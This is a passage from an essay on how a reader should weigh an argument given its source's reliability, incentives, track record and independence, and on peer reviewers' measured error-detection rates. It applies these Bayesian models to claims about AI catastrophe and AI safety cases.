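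Barrett and colleagues expect developers to reason towards the conclusion they want when they assess their own systems. They recommend that other people, including some from outside the company, attack the safety case as a prosecutor attacks the defence's account in court. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident. One of the people involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

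## How a source's record and motives enter the calculation

An outside reviewer with no wish to confirm a safety claim deserves more weight than a developer who would lose money if the claim failed. To work out how much more, a reader needs a rule for estimating the probability of a flaw from what she knows about the source. Philosophers have studied such rules because most of what anyone knows comes from other people, whose reliability is uncertain. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent rules, published by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003 and by Erik Olsson in 2011.

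### A reliable source or a coin toss

Bovens and Hartmann's model has two kinds of source. A reliable source asserts a claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with a fixed probability a, called the assertion rate, whether or not the claim is true. The reader does not know which kind of source she is dealing with. She starts with a probability r that the source is reliable, which is her trust in it, and a probability h that the claim is true.

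Suppose the source asserts the claim. Either it is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability hr, or it is unreliable and asserted the claim anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. Her trust after hearing the claim is therefore

hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Both kinds of source might assert a true claim, but only an unreliable one would assert a false one. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false, is

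(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

She multiplies her odds on the claim by this number.

Suppose a group claims that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The reader initially gives the claim a 5% chance and is 70% sure that the group is reliable. The table shows her updated probability for three assertion rates.

| Assertion rate | Likelihood ratio | Trust afterwards | Belief in the claim afterwards |
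|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no stake either way) | 5.7 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.9 (the group gains from the claim) | 3.6 | 11% | 16% |
| 0.1 (the group loses by the claim) | 24.3 | 54% | 56% |

With an assertion rate of 0.5, her belief in the claim more than quadruples, while her trust in the group drops from 70% to 19%. A reliable group asserts only what is true, so she would expect it to assert this claim just 5% of the time. An unreliable group would assert it half the time, so hearing the claim is good evidence that the group is unreliable. In general, trust falls when h is below a and rises when h is above a. If a reader began with a 50% belief in the claim, her trust in the group would stay at 70% and her belief would rise to 85%.

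Surprise is therefore a legitimate reason to doubt a source, but only if the reader had good grounds for her own opinion. If her 5% was ill-founded, she will trust a good source less because it disagrees with her.

### What the source stands to gain

A source's incentives affect the assertion rate, a. A company that sells AI systems has a reason to call them safe, and an organisation that raises money to prevent AI catastrophe has a reason to call the danger large, whether or not the claim is true. In each case a is high for the convenient claim, so the reader learns less from hearing it. Merdes and colleagues kept a at 0.5, as Bovens and Hartmann had done, but they note that changing it can have large effects.

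An assertion can still be evidence when its source has an incentive to make it. Even if an unreliable group would always make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − r), or 3.3 in the example, because a reliable group would have denied the claim if it were false, despite its interests. The assertion provides no evidence when the source would say the same thing regardless of what it found. For example, an official who followed CERN's instruction to describe the risk as zero would be an unreliable source on that question, even if they were a good physicist.

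So a strong incentive can lower r as well as raise a. If the reader's trust starts at 50% instead of 70% and a is 0.9, her belief ends at 10%.

Testimony against interest is strong evidence because an unreliable source would rarely volunteer a claim against its own interest, so the most likely explanation is that the claim is true. A source's stake in a question therefore weakens the claims that serve its interest and strengthens those that go against it. If an AI company's assertion rate for "our system is safe" is 0.9, its rate for "our system is dangerous" is 0.1, and its warning has a likelihood ratio of 24.

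It can be hard to tell whether a claim serves its source's interests. A company that warns about its own technology may invite regulation and scare off customers. But the warning may also benefit the company by making its products look powerful or encouraging rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In the example, the reader would give the warning a probability of 56% if it went against the company's interests and 16% if it served them. A reader who dislikes the conclusion will be tempted to assume that the warning is self-serving.

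Beliefs can also come before incentives. Suppose a researcher joined an AI safety organisation because its arguments were convincing, and now has a salary that depends on them. The salary cannot explain why the researcher first believed the arguments, though it may explain why the researcher never reconsidered them.

### From an unreliable source to a flawed argument

The model is about sources, whereas the flaw probability is about arguments. The simplest way to connect them is to assume that a reliable source's argument is sound and an unreliable source's argument is flawed. The reader's trust after hearing the claim is then P(A), and with an assertion rate of 0.5 the flaw probability is 81%. If the source is unreliable, its assertion carries no information and the claim goes back to 5%, which is the fallback probability. Putting these into the formula from Ord and colleagues gives

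P(X) = (1 × 0.19) + (0.05 × 0.81) ≈ 0.23

This matches the table. Bovens and Hartmann's model is a special case of that formula in which the stated probability is one. About 4 of the 23 percentage points arise because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The assumption that links sources to arguments is only roughly right, because careful people make mistakes and biased people sometimes write sound arguments, especially when the facts happen to favour their side or when they have borrowed the reasoning from someone careful. The 81% is best taken as a starting point for a reader who knows only the argument's conclusion and author.

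Both models also assume that the source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. Merdes and colleagues defend this assumption for ordinary claims but give as an exception the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, makes anyone who reports on it less likely to be reliable. AI safety may be another exception, since systems that are hard to understand make both a catastrophe and a mistaken safety argument more likely.

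### The most that one source can prove

The likelihood ratio can also be written as

1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

This expression is an upper limit on what the source can prove, because it assumes that a reliable source is never wrong. It does not depend on the quality of the argument.

When evidence falls short of proof, the likelihood ratio stays below the ceiling. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, explain that the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio. Suppose a reliable group would find and report a certain piece of evidence every time if the claim were true, and one time in ten if it were false. The evidence alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reader gives the group a 70% chance of being reliable, and the assertion rate is 0.5, the ratio falls to 3.9. If the evidence were a hundred times stronger,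 the ratio would rise to 5.6, just under the ceiling of 5.7.

Authors who want to persuade a doubtful reader gain little by adding evidence that she has to take on trust. Moving her from 5% to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of 361, which would require her to be 99.4% sure of their reliability beforehand. Higher trust, an independent source or a check on the argument would move her further.

### Adding a track record

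The 70% was a guess. A reader can do better by starting with a base rate and adjusting it for the author's own record. Suppose that 5% of the published arguments in a field are flawed. This figure is only an illustration, since measured base rates differ between fields. She can represent it by a beta distribution written Beta(1, 19), which works as if she had already seen 20 of the author's works and one had been flawed. Auditors then examine ten real works by the author and find flaws in three. Her new estimate is

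(1 + 3) / (20 + 10) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. This is well below the raw rate of 30%, because ten works are a small sample and an author of average care will occasionally do that badly. If the auditors had found no flaws, the estimate would have fallen only from 5% to about 3%.

The weight of 20 works reflects how much authors in the field differ. If they are all about equally careful, the base rate should count for more. Beta(5, 95), which has the same 5% average, then puts the author's flaw rate at about 7%. If a few careless people produce most of the flaws, the base rate should count for less, and Beta(0.25, 4.75) gives about 22%.

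Auditors often choose works that already look suspicious, which makes an author's record seem worse than it is. They also miss flaws. If they catch only half, finding three suggests there are about six in total, and the estimate rises to 23%. An author's record on one task is also weak evidence about their work on a very different one, such as when someone with ten sound papers on image recognition argues that AI will escape human control.

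A small difference between two authors' records can make a large difference to the reader's belief when the conclusion is surprising. In the earlier example, where the claim starts with a 5% chance of being true and the assertion rate is 0.5, an author with a 5% flaw probability would raise the reader's belief in the claim to 67%, while an author with a 13% flaw probability would raise it to only 42%. After the reader hears the claim, the flaw probability would be 34% for the first author and 61% for the second.

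### Passing a check

The reader, or someone she trusts, may be able to check part of the argument. The check's detection rate, d, is the probability that it finds a flaw if one exists. If the check never rejects a sound argument, a flawed argument passes with probability 1 − d, so passing multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d.

The unchecked argument had an 81% chance of being flawed, or odds of about 4.3 to 1. Passing a check that finds 30% of flaws reduces the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Passing one that finds 80% reduces them to about 0.86 to 1, or 46%. Experiments on readers and reviewers, discussed later, give measured values of d.

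The 80% check has the same effect as if the source had been arguing against its interest, with an assertion rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Either way, bad arguments for the claim would reach the reader only a fifth as often. An author with an obvious incentive can therefore make up for it by submitting to a good audit.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but only if they look for different things. It takes five independent checks that each catch 30% of flaws to do better than one that catches 80%. If all five reviewers check the arithmetic and none examines the model, the last four add almost nothing.

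A reader who finds an argument convincing has also checked it, but her own detection rate may be close to zero. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, whose theories were also persuasive but contradicted each other, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

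Alexander points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true, and the listener should keep their prior belief. In the notation used here, d is zero and the odds of a flaw do not change.

His experience suggests a test for other readers who are unsure how often they catch flaws in arguments about AI risk. They could read the best case that catastrophe is likely and the best case that it is very unlikely. If both seem compelling, they have missed at least one flaw and should put little weight on how convincing either argument feels.

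Alexander does not recommend this attitude for everything. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, since only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong. The policy also works only where there is an authority to defer to. Archaeologists broadly agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but the reviews of Carlsmith's report showed that the people who know most about AI disagree about catastrophe. A reader who ignores all their arguments still has a prior, which probably came from earlier arguments she could not check either.

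### Learning whom to trust from unverified claims

Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable source is random, so it can never be worse than useless. Olsson's model also allows for systematic liars. The reader considers every possible degree of reliability x, from 1 for a source that is always right, through 0.5 for one that guesses, to 0 for one that is always wrong. If M is the average of her distribution over x, her belief after the source asserts the claim is

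Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

She also shifts her distribution towards high values of x if she thought the claim likely, and towards low values if she thought it unlikely.

This flexibility has the odd consequence that a reader can decide a source is a liar only because it keeps saying something she doubts. Suppose she starts with an average of two-thirds and hears a claim that she puts at 5%. Her belief rises to about 10%, and the average falls to 52%. If the source repeats the claim and she updates again, the average falls to 43%, which is worse than guessing. From then on, each repetition lowers her belief. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a reader's prior opinion can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim.

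They tested both models by simulation, building on an earlier study of Olsson's. Each simulated reader received ten reports from one source about whether a single claim was true. The source's accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. One reader followed Olsson's model, another followed a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's, and a third kept its trust fixed at about two-thirds. The researchers scored each reader's final belief by its squared distance from the truth.

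When the readers started at 50% confidence in the claim, all three did about equally well, so adjusting trust brought almost no benefit. None of them could identify a liar, because they all began with mild trust and could judge the source only by its consistency, which doesn't distinguish a consistent liar from a consistent truth-teller. Starting with neutral trust would not have helped the reader in Olsson's model, because at 50% trust the reports carry no information.

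The researchers then told the readers how often claims of this kind were true. This improved the readers' estimates of the source's reliability, especially when nearly all such claims were true or nearly all were false, but it improved the accuracy of their beliefs much less. In those cases the readers relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports. When the source was highly reliable, the reader using Olsson's model did worse with this information than without it.

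Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of learning how reliable a source is when nobody has verified its past claims. They contrast this with a pregnancy test, whose results people can check against what happens later. The simulated readers had less information than real ones, since they received only yes-or-no reports with no reasoning to inspect. Still, the result is a reason for caution about rating people who write about AI by how plausible their conclusions seem, since such a rating mostly measures agreement with the rater.

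### When several sources agree

Agreement among independent sources can make a surprising claim believable. Suppose that a second and a third group, each trusted at 70% and with an assertion rate of 0.5, also say that AI will cause a catastrophe. If all three groups are independent, the reader's belief in the claim rises from 5% to 23% after the first report, 63% after the second and 91% after the third. Her trust in the first group falls from 70% to 19% after its own report, then recovers to 52% and 75% as the others agree, since three unreliable groups would probably not have agreed. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, describe this fall and recovery as a prediction of Bovens and Hartmann's model for unlikely claims.

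They also point out that a shared background weakens the effect. If several doctors examine a patient separately but all took the same poor course, their agreement is weaker evidence. The table compares three cases: three independent groups, three groups from one community that are either all reliable or all unreliable, and three groups of which two copy the first.

| Groups asserting the claim | Independent | One community | Copies of the first |
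|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 63% | 35% | 23% |
| 3 | 91% | 51% | 23% |

A shared incentive makes agreement even weaker evidence. If ten groups belong to one community and each has an assertion rate of 0.9, their unanimous claim brings the reader's credence to only 29%. A single group with no stake would have brought it to 23%. The ten could be safety researchers who learned the case for catastrophe from the same few texts, or engineers whose pay depends on the same product.

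Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how novices can choose between authorities, proves that agreement adds no evidence when one person merely copies another. If followers believe whatever their guru believes, they are equally likely to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement doesn't change the likelihood ratio. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, provided the 80% does not depend on whether the guru is right. Agreement counts as further evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true, perhaps because they have separate evidence or have tested the first person's reasons.

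Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible gap is that a follower's choice of guru is itself evidence of the guru's reliability if the follower compared several gurus and had some skill at spotting the good ones. The choice would not help the reader if the follower made it because they liked the guru's conclusion.

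Dependence also leads to the double counting that *In defence of epistemic modesty* warns about. In its example, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely, but she moves to 60% after talking to Adam. Charlie's own view is 40%. If he averages the three current figures, he gets 60% rather than the roughly 53% he would get from their separate judgements, because he has counted Adam's view one and a half times.

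A reader can also double-count a single source. Suppose one group asserts the claim twice, and an unreliable group would toss the coin again each time. If the reader considers both assertions together, she should trust the group at 32% and believe the claim at 35%. If she instead updates on the first assertion and uses the results as her starting point for the second, she gets 10% and 30%. After the first assertion, her belief in the claim and her trust in the group are linked, because the group is probably reliable if the claim is true. When she ignores this link, she counts the same surprise against the group twice.

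Merdes and colleagues accept that the joint calculation is the correct one but see a drawback. Because it always goes back to the original value of r, what the reader has since learned about the source never affects how she weighs its reports on the claim. In reality, a group that says something once will usually say it again, so the second assertion adds nothing and she should stay at 19% and 23%.

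It is also easy to double-count incentives. A base rate taken from audits of company reports already includes the flaws caused by the companies' motives. A reader who starts from that rate and then trusts a typical company report less because of the company's motives has counted those motives twice.

### Choosing between experts

When sources contradict each other, a reader's conclusion depends heavily on how much they already trusted each source. Suppose one organisation says that AI will cause a catastrophe and another says that it will not. Two readers both start at 50% on the chance of a catastrophe, and both use an assertion rate of 0.5. One trusts the first organisation at 80% and the second at 20%, and the other does the reverse. After hearing both statements, the first reader is at 86% and the second at 14%. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*,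 analysed models of this kind and found that different levels of trust are enough to drive people apart on the same evidence, even if they process it without bias. Different starting opinions about the claim cannot drive people apart in this way if they place the same trust in each source.

Readers need grounds for trusting a source that do not depend on their opinion of its claim. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: how well the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, whether qualified judges rate them highly, what interests they have, and how their past claims turned out.

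A novice who cannot follow a technical debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves many unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that quick and smooth replies may come from debating practice. An industry's paid advocate can also learn such replies. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) is much more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

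The number of experts on each side is easier to find out, but Goldman's proof shows that it means little unless the experts are partly independent, and Levy argues that a novice cannot judge whether they are. Scientists constantly and rightly depend on each other. A biologist may rely on the theory of evolution without being an expert in it, and people who work in one laboratory often cannot repeat their colleagues' part of the work. Only someone who knows the field can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. An outsider trying to judge critics' claim that climate science suffers from groupthink therefore needs the expertise that Goldman's signs were meant to replace.

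Ratings and credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree are certifying that the candidate has mastered methods and facts that they accept. If the whole field is mistaken, they are certifying that the candidate has learned its mistakes.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover, and Goldman thinks it is reasonable to prefer an expert who has none, though often both experts have them. He worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, because the other experts a novice might consult will share it. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, expertise is evidence of competence but little evidence that an expert's motives have not influenced their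 conclusions.

Levy concludes that people use signs like these to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Whether they find good or bad new sources therefore depends on the quality of the ones they started with. This is a serious objection to relying on debates and head counts.

Past claims are less exposed to this problem because some of them eventually become easy for anyone to check. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer could have assessed it when he wrote, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it by looking up. A novice who repeatedly sees such predictions come true can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the forecaster knows something.

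Goldman adds that precise successes are hard to explain by luck. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a correct answer to a yes-or-no question doubles the odds that a source is reliable, since an unreliable one would be right half the time. A correct choice among a thousand equally likely answers multiplies the odds by a thousand. The model's penalty for failure is too large, however, because a single wrong answer reduces trust to zero.

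Goldman concedes that a novice can only occasionally find out the records of both experts in a dispute. The main prediction about AI catastrophe cannot be checked in time to be useful. But many people who argue about it have also predicted what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year, and a novice can check those predictions when the year arrives. Getting them right is evidence of competence at forecasting technology. It is weaker evidence of competence at forecasting catastrophe, which also depends on how governments, companies and the AI systems themselves would behave in conditions nobody has yet observed.

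## Experiments on whether readers weigh sources well and catch errors

Bovens and Hartmann's model describes how a reader should combine a claim with her trust in its source. Psychologists have tested whether people do anything like this, usually with short invented stories. Medical journals have also run experiments in which researchers put errors into a manuscript and measure what share of them the reviewers find.

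### One experiment or fifty

Hahn and colleagues ran two of the psychological experiments. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe because he has read about experimental evidence that it has no side effects. Depending on the version, the evidence comes from one experiment or fifty, and he read about it in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The other dialogues concerned a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console and a dress in a shop.

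The published test statistics imply that a reliable source raised the rating by about 2.9 points and stronger evidence raised it by about 1.8. Stronger evidence raised it by roughly 2.3 points when the source was reliable but only 1.3 when the source was unreliable. The Bayesian account predicts a pattern like this because it limits how much evidence from a doubtful source can change a reader's belief.

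In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates read the slogan for an energy drink called FIZZ and rated how far they believed it would raise their energy levels. They rated this again after reading a longer message, which came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strong version cited scientific tests in which an ingredient improved athletes' speed by 6% and their endurance by 7%. A middling version relied on praise from sportspeople, and a very weak one was about the bubbles.

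The source made a clear difference only to the middling message. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with the Bayesian account, in which a better source has most effect when belief has room to move and least near the ends of the scale. But that account does not explain the strong message very well, because students who got it from the watchdog averaged only 7.6 out of 10, which left belief room to move. A spammer can invent a test result, so a reader who distrusts the email should discount its figures. Yet the statistics imply that belief rose about 0.7 points more when the figures came by email. With 20 students in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but the students showed no sign of discounting the figures from the email. Readers of a technical report on AI may be similarly tempted to accept precise figures that they have no way to verify.

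### When a claim sounds wrong

A surprising claim should lower trust in its source, according to both Bovens and Hartmann's model and Olsson's. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people respond this way. In one of their stories, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Some participants rated how convincing the recommendation was before and after they learned who made it. Others rated Michael's reliability before and after they learned what he recommended.

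The first volunteers came mostly through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden. A second set came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The table gives the average changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What changed | Lund volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
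| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last result in the second column is inconclusive, because its 95% interval runs from −0.64 to +0.22. A third experiment, with 416 people, gives the idea more support. Participants read that Michael had said something expected or something surprising, and then rated how convincing they found a new claim from him that was neither, such as that a certain medicine can prevent heart attacks. Although nobody had asked them to think about his reliability, they rated the new claim 0.64 points higher if his first one had been expected.

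People therefore seem to trust a source less, at least sometimes, when it makes a surprising claim. The participants did not know that these claims were false. Before they heard who was speaking, they had rated the claims at about 3 out of 10 in the first sample and 4.3 in the second. Collins and colleagues warn that this habit can drive groups apart, since each will treat the other's opinions as evidence that it is unreliable. Without checking anything, someone who finds an AI catastrophe absurd will trust a group less for predicting one, and someone who finds it obvious will trust a company less for denying it.

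Participants believed a claim less after an unreliable source asserted it. This fits Olsson's model but not Bovens and Hartmann's, in which no source can lower belief in a claim by asserting it. But the evidence against Bovens and Hartmann's model is weaker than it looks in the table. A drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive, so participants may have been reacting to that. They also rated how "convincing" each claim was, which is not quite the same as how probable they thought it was.

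### Three economists from one school

*Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) tested on 100 people whether agreement between sources is less convincing when they share a background. Participants imagined a news programme about whether the UK stock market would fall by more than 30% within six months, and read that the historical chance of such a crash was 5%. Three economists then said in turn that they were completely certain of a crash.

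Average belief in a crash rose from 29% to 65%. Trust in the first economist fell after the first report and recovered as the others agreed, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. Participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. Belief fell to 32% if the school had a bad reputation and to 55% if it had an excellent one. The excellent school gives the better test of dependence, because a bad school is also a reason to think the economists incompetent.

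The participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but it is hard to tell whether they changed them enough. At the start, they rated economists' reliability at 64% on average. If that means a 64% chance that an economist is always right, three independent reports should have raised a 29% belief to about 90% or more, whatever the assertion rate. If it means that economists are right 64% of the time, the reports should have raised the belief to about 70%, close to what participants gave. Madsen and colleagues did not measure the assertion rate, and they call their study exploratory.

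Participants had just read that the chance of a crash was historically 5%, yet their starting estimates averaged 29%. They may have had other reasons to expect a crash. But if economists are right 64% of the time, three of them predicting a crash would raise a reader's estimate from 5% to only about 23%. In this story, the poor prior probably affected the final answer more than any mistake in weighing the sources.

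All these experiments used content that anyone could judge at a glance, unlike the steps of a long technical argument. The sources were also easy to rank. People who make arguments about AI catastrophe seldom differ in reliability as much as *Science* and a spam email do, and many of them are capable people with mixed motives.

Collins and colleagues distinguish a source whose word is itself the evidence from one that passes evidence on, like a laboratory that reports a test result to a doctor. A long argument usually involves both, as well as a chain of reasoning, which none of the stories contained. They also describe older research in which people relied on the source when a topic mattered little to them and on the argument when it mattered more. If the same holds for AI, the readers who care most will judge arguments for themselves, though they may be unable to check them.

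### Errors planted in manuscripts

Readers who cannot check an argument often rely on someone who has checked it. In science this is usually a peer reviewer, a researcher who assesses a manuscript for a journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, measured how many errors reviewers find. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to take part.

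In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), all the reviewers assessed a first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a package to work through at home, and a third group received neither. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Across all the groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

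Training helped a little. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who had attended the training day and 3.14 for those with the package. By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* and found only this one that measured error detection. It reported overall averages of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, and rated the evidence as low-certainty.

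An earlier trial at the *BMJ* had produced a similar rate. The researchers put eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The typical reviewer among the 221 who replied found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' identities from some reviewers made no significant difference to how many errors they found, though those reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection. Knowing who the authors were may therefore have affected reviewers' verdicts without helping them find errors.

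A paper's result can also affect how closely reviewers look. In another experiment, reviewers received a fabricated manuscript that reported either a positive result or no effect. They detected more errors in the no-effect version and scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. Detection rates therefore depend on both the reviewer and the paper's conclusion. Suppose a sympathetic reviewer finds 20% of flaws and a hostile one finds 40%. If the probability of a flaw is 30% before review, a clean review from the sympathetic reviewer lowers it to about 26%, and one from the hostile reviewer lowers it to about 20%.

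### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than the ones authors make by accident. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, though on average they had found only about two of the nine major errors. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew they were in a study, so they may have tried less hard than usual.

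Knowing that they were in a study could equally have made the reviewers more careful. Some discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published articles. A few of them concluded that someone had deliberately corrupted the text and looked harder, while others assumed that a published paper must be good. In the earlier *BMJ* trial, one group did not know that they were in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups in the number of errors detected. This gives some reassurance that knowing about the study did not greatly affect the results.

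Authors and their colleagues also usually read a manuscript several times before submitting it, which removes many of the obvious natural errors, whereas planted errors are added after these readings. A planted error may also clash with the rest of the text, because the authors wrote the rest around the correct version.

Detection rates for natural errors are indeed lower. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a case in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial.

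If the 95% is an average per reader, readers found about two discrepancies each. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trials found two or three errors out of eight or nine. People may tend to report two or three problems and then stop, however many there are. The percentages would then depend mostly on how many errors a paper contains, and a reviewer's chance of finding a single serious flaw could be higher than any of them.

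A checklist makes it harder for readers to stop checking early. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared novices using an online checklist with the journals' usual reviewers. Both groups judged 119 manuscripts on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched their main outcome. On average, the novices classified 6.39 of the nine points correctly and the usual reviewers 5.03. Coin tosses would average 4.5. However, these points concern what authors report, and a fully reported argument can still be wrong.

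Hahn and colleagues' paper contains a natural error, which survived peer review. They give the interaction between source and message in the energy-drink experiment an F statistic, a measure of an effect's size relative to random variation, of 16.16. The source's effects on the three separate messages have F statistics of 1.87, 3.44 and 12.36, and its overall effect has one of 5.35. Since the groups were of equal size, these numbers determine the interaction:

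(1.87 + 3.44 + 12.36 − 5.35) / 2 = 6.16

The extra digit is probably a misprint. The figure for the overall effect of the message, 25.53, is also inconsistent with the other figures, which imply about 10.9. Neither error is a flaw in the sense used here, because both effects remain statistically significant. A reviewer can find both errors with simple arithmetic, but has to think of doing it.

### How far a clean review should lower the flaw probability

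The table applies the measured rates to three starting points, using the earlier rule that passing a check multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d.

| Measured rate | d | Flaw probability starts at 10% | Starts at 30% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the report with 39 discrepancies | 5% | 9.5% | 29% | 59% |
| Reviewers of real trials, reporting deficiencies | 20% | 8.2% | 26% | 55% |
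| *BMJ* reviewers, planted major errors | 30% | 7.2% | 23% | 51% |
| *BMJ* reviewers with training, planted major errors | 36% | 6.6% | 22% | 49% |

A clean review from one such reviewer should make a reader slightly more confident. Suppose she thinks the report that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if it is. A clean review from someone who catches 30% of flaws moves her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400. To reach 1 in 50,000, she would need clean reviews from 14 people who each catch 30% of flaws independently of the others.

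Real reviewers are unlikely to be that independent, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers most often noticed the biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper found it. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching an easy flaw and a 5% chance of catching a hard one. The average is still 30%. If reviewers were independent and all flaws equally hard, three reviewers would miss 34% of flaws and ten would miss 3%. With the mixture, three miss 47% and ten still miss 30%, nearly all of them hard.

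A check can also raise false alarms. If it rejects sound arguments with probability f, passing it multiplies the odds of a flaw by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

If a reviewer rejects 30% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones, an argument that had a 30% chance of being flawed still has a 27% chance after the reviewer accepts it. The *BMJ* trials could not measure how often reviewers reject sound work, because every manuscript sent to reviewers contained errors.

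The same formula applies to a language model used as a checker. Suppose, for illustration, that one model flags 60% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones. Passing its check multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.8. A second model flags 30% of flawed arguments and no sound ones, so passing its check multiplies the odds by 0.7. A clean result from the second model is therefore stronger evidence that an argument is sound, even though that model catches half as many flawed arguments. But if a competent person reviews the first model's objections and discards all the false ones and no others, its factor falls to 0.4, which makes it the better check.

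### Flaws that nobody plants

To score how well reviewers catch errors, researchers need errors that everyone agrees are errors. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the researchers put ten errors into each manuscript by breaking published guidelines on how to report a study. Such errors have a known correction, so a marker can tell whether a reviewer has found them.

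Experimenters can rarely plant flaws in the background theory, because they would have to recognise the flaws first. Nobody in Lord Kelvin's day could have planted his mistake about the age of the Earth, since nobody would have recognised it as a mistake. Omissions are hard to test because they leave no false sentence for a reviewer to mark. If an experimenter today left lithium-7 out of a description of the Castle Bravo bomb, a reviewer would have to know enough to notice that it was missing. Arguments about AI catastrophe pose both problems, since experts disagree about what a correct theory of advanced AI would be and which routes to disaster an argument should cover.

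The evidence on medical papers suggests that reviewers are worse at finding such flaws. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those that concern the context of a study. A small, preliminary study by other researchers is consistent with that warning. They scored the reviews of 12 *BMJ* articles on how well they dealt with errors, and the median score was 4.5 for errors in the study itself and 2 for errors in the mental model behind it.

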